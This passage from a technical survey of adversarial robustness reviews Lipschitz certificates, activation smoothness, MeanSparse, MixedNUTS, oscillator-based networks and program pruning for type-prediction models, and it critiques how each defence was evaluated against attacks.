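A Lipschitz network limits how far its output can move when its input moves. Let g(x) be the margin by which the correct class leads. The margin has Lipschitz constant L if

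|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

for every pair of inputs. If the margin at x is m, no change with an ℓ2 length below m/L can reduce it to zero, which gives a certificate.

Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change gives a valid L. A ReLU never stretches a change, so its factor is 1. In the small network from the section on verification, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both sets of weights stretch a change by at most √2, so L is 2. At the input (1, 0.5) the margin is 1, which certifies a radius of 0.5. The radius is exact in this case, because the margin reaches zero at (1, 0), which is 0.5 away.

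In deep networks the product is usually far too large. If each of 20 layers can stretch a change by 1.5, L is above 3,300 and a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.003. Designers therefore restrict the weights so that no layer stretches a change. The guarantee doesn't depend on adversarial training, but the network still has to learn wide margins. With L = 1, this bound requires a margin of 1.74 to cover every change of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. A function that changes slowly has trouble separating similar images by that much, so clean accuracy tends to fall.

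### Smoother activation functions

Each neuron applies an activation function to its input. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Smooth replacements often improve adversarial training, and earlier researchers attributed this to the better gradients that smooth functions give the attack used in training.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how smooth the curve should be. One of their three families of curves is

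σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx)).

Its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, has a maximum of α/2. The usual version, called Swish, has α = 1 and so a maximum of 0.5. As α grows, the curve approaches ReLU.

Across two architectures, two image sets and three kinds of adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10. By this measure, ordinary Swish is too smooth. Yu and colleagues suggest that a gentler curve limits what the network can compute, while a sharper one leads training to solutions that generalise poorly. They trained each setting only once, so small differences within the best range mean little. Every network in the study had adversarial training, so the results show only how to improve that training.

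### MeanSparse and MixedNUTS

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies a network after adversarial training is complete. For each feature channel, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation s over the training images. Just before each activation function, it replaces any value within α·s of the mean with the mean and leaves other values unchanged. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the mean contribute little to classification, but an attacker can still exploit them.

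Suppose μ is 2 and the threshold is 0.1. A value of 2.06 becomes 2, which erases a perturbation of 0.06. But an attacker who moves a value from 2.09 to 2.11 changes the output from 2 to 2.11, which is more than five times the change in the input. JPEG compression has the same weakness.

On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It also raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 (42.67 to 44.78) and ImageNet (59.56 to 62.12). However, the gradient is zero wherever the operator outputs the mean. Amini and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to training with the operator in place, but it also obstructs three of AutoAttack's four attacks. The adapted attack reduced the CIFAR-10 result to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the unmodified network's score, so the gains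 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet need the same test.

*MixedNUTS* (2024) combines a robust classifier with a more accurate ordinary one, without further training. In outline, the class probabilities are

(1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x),

where g is the ordinary classifier and h the robust one. An attacker can make g completely confident of a wrong class. The mixture still gives h's answer if h's top class leads by more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.6, the lead has to exceed 0.67. MixedNUTS therefore reshapes the robust classifier's logits, so that it is more confident where it is likely to be right, and chooses the settings by a grid search.

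MixedNUTS reached 95.19 per cent clean accuracy and 69.71 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An earlier design, which trained an extra network to do the mixing, reached 95.23 per cent clean and 68.06 per cent robust accuracy. Bunzel attributes the smallest loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to MixedNUTS, but the figure matches the earlier design. The robustness comes from adversarial training, and mixing recovers some clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' single vision transformer has since achieved higher clean and robust accuracy.

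### Robustness from oscillators?

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) claims 76.63 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than the leading adversarially trained networks. Its method, oscillatory predictive learning, used about 1/358 as much computing as Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

Its neurons are oscillators, each represented by an arrow of length 1. At every step, the input and the neighbouring oscillators turn the arrow, and the network rescales it to length 1. This is meant to pull a perturbed feature back towards its neighbours. The network first learns to predict the features of one altered view of an image from another, then trains on labelled images in the ordinary way. The oscillators alone gave 64.98 per cent robust accuracy. A ResNet-50 with the same pretraining had almost no robust accuracy.

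The arrows start in random directions, so Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences. It contains only the two Auto-PGD attacks, which they ran with 20 random draws per step. They also ran longer PGD attacks, Square Attack and a transfer attack, which is more than many papers do. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
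|---|---|
| None | 86.81 |
| Square Attack | 81.81 |
| AutoAttack, randomised version | 76.63 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10 |
| PGD images transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59 |

The last row shows that the headline figure is too high. Adversarial images made on an ordinary network, with no knowledge of the oscillators, lowered accuracy more than attacks with full access did. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59 per cent, and the white-box attacks missed many adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further, and PGD was still finding new errors between 50 and 100 steps.

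The comparison with other randomised defences is also weak. It lists DiffPure at 71.29 per cent under the same kind of test, but DiffPure kept only 42.75 per cent when Du and colleagues computed its full gradient.

The robustness is also fragile. With arrows in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06 per cent, but robust accuracy fell to 0.03 per cent. Two further runs with the same listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85 and 30.13 per cent. Randomness in training or an unlisted difference could explain the gap.

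Even 60 per cent without adversarial training would be remarkable if it survived a serious adaptive attack. An attacker could start from the transferred images and refine them using the network's own gradients, or attack a simplified copy of the network, as Zhang and colleagues did. Habibi and colleagues also trained a version with fixed starting directions, and the full AutoAttack would be a fair minimum test of that version.

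### Dropping the parts of a program that don't matter

Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, changed both the design and the training of a model that predicts types in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as "number" or "string". It makes a separate prediction for each position in a program. Their example is a function that converts part of a colour code to a number:

```js
(hex, radix) => {
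    v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
    red = v >> 16;
}
```

In the paper's example, renaming hex to color leaves every type unchanged, but the model then predicts the wrong types for both color and substring. The paper argues that adversarial training helps only a little because the model reads the whole program for every prediction, so an edit anywhere can affect any prediction.

To predict what parseInt returns, it is enough to know that the program calls parseInt with two arguments. Let p(x) be the part of program x that the model keeps. If an edit changes only parts that p drops, then p(x′) = p(x), and

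f(p(x′)) = f(p(x)).

The classifier receives exactly the same input, so every attack that relies on the dropped parts fails. The same argument supports canonical renaming, but here it also covers edits other than renaming. It holds only if the attacker can't influence what p keeps.

The method represents the program as a graph whose nodes come from the syntax tree. Extra links connect successive uses of a variable and connect return statements to their function.

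1. The model learns to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold.
2. The gradient of the loss with respect to each node's vector measures how much that node matters to a prediction.
3. A solver finds the smallest set of links that still connects the important nodes to the position in question, and the method drops the rest.
4. Adversarial training continues on the smaller graphs. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the graphs stop shrinking.
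5. The finished model writes its confident predictions into the programs, and another model trains on the positions that remain.

The rule for keeping a link depends only on the kind of link and the kinds of node at its ends. It doesn't use names, so renaming hex can't bring hex back into the input. Inserted code can still enter the input if it attaches through a kind of link that the rule keeps. In some cases, so little of the program is left that a defender could check every valid renaming one by one.

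The attack tried up to 1,300 rounds of edits per prediction. Besides renaming and adding dead code, it could change values, such as 2 to 7 or true to false, which alters what the program does but not its types. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct on unaltered programs, then the percentage that stayed correct under every edit tried.

| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Full method |
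|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a sequence of syntax-tree nodes | 88.2 / 44.9 | 87.5 / 51.9 | not applicable |
| DeepTyper, a sequence with links between uses of a name | 88.4 / 52.4 | 87.1 / 55.1 | not applicable |
| GCN, a simple graph network | 82.6 / 49.1 | 81.9 / 49.3 | not reported |
| GNT, a graph transformer | 89.3 / 47.4 | 88.3 / 50.0 | 86.6 / 62.3 |
| GGNN, a gated graph network | 86.7 / 52.1 | 86.1 / 57.9 | 87.7 / 67.0 |

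For GGNN, adversarial training added 5.8 points of robustness and the other steps added 9.1, while accuracy rose slightly. Every model that used the full method was also adversarially trained, so these results don't show how much pruning would achieve alone.

A stricter setting lets the model answer only when it is almost certain. With this setting, GNT had 99.93 per cent accuracy and 99.98 per cent robustness, but it abstained on about 70 per cent of positions. The robustness measure counts abstentions as robust, so a model that never answered would score 100 per cent. GNT answered correctly on 29.3 per cent of unaltered positions and kept the correct answer under every edit in 90 per cent of those cases, so it was both useful and robust on about 26 per cent of all positions. For most of the other positions it had answered correctly, an attacker could force it to abstain.

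Ramakrishnan and colleagues object that the method requires solving a computationally demanding optimisation problem and training several models. Bielik and Vechev report that the solver took less than a second in all their experiments, so the repeated training probably takes more time. A gradient-guided attack might do more damage than their greedy search.

### Do syntax graphs and data flow help?

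Renaming an identifier such as hex leaves every node and link in a program's graph in place, including the links between the identifier's uses. But in most graph models, each node also includes its text, so the new name still enters the network.

Bielik and Vechev's results suggest that representing code as a graph does little for robustness by itself. With ordinary training, their graph models had robustness between 47.4 and 52.1 per cent, and their two sequence models had 44.9 and 52.4 per cent. In Han and colleagues' tests of defect detection, the renaming attack ALERT succeeded on 79 per cent of programs against GraphCodeBERT, which uses data flow, and on 47 per cent against CodeBERT. Data flow may not have caused that difference, but it didn't prevent renaming attacks.

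A designer could remove variable names from the graph's nodes. As with canonical placeholders, renaming a variable would then have no effect on the model's output, but the model would lose the information in the names. Unlike numbered placeholders, the graph would hardly change if an attacker added an unused variable, because the links among the other variables would stay the same.

Pruning is harder to apply to defect detection than to type prediction. An expression's type usually depends on a few nearby nodes, whereas a defect may depend on any statement in the function. In av_fft_init, a pruned model would have to keep the calls to av_malloc, ff_fft_init and av_freep, but could drop the names nbits and inverse, which would have stopped the renaming attack on those two parameters. But a rule that drops too much could hide the defect, and an attacker who knew the rule could try to write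 a vulnerability that depends on the parts it ignores.
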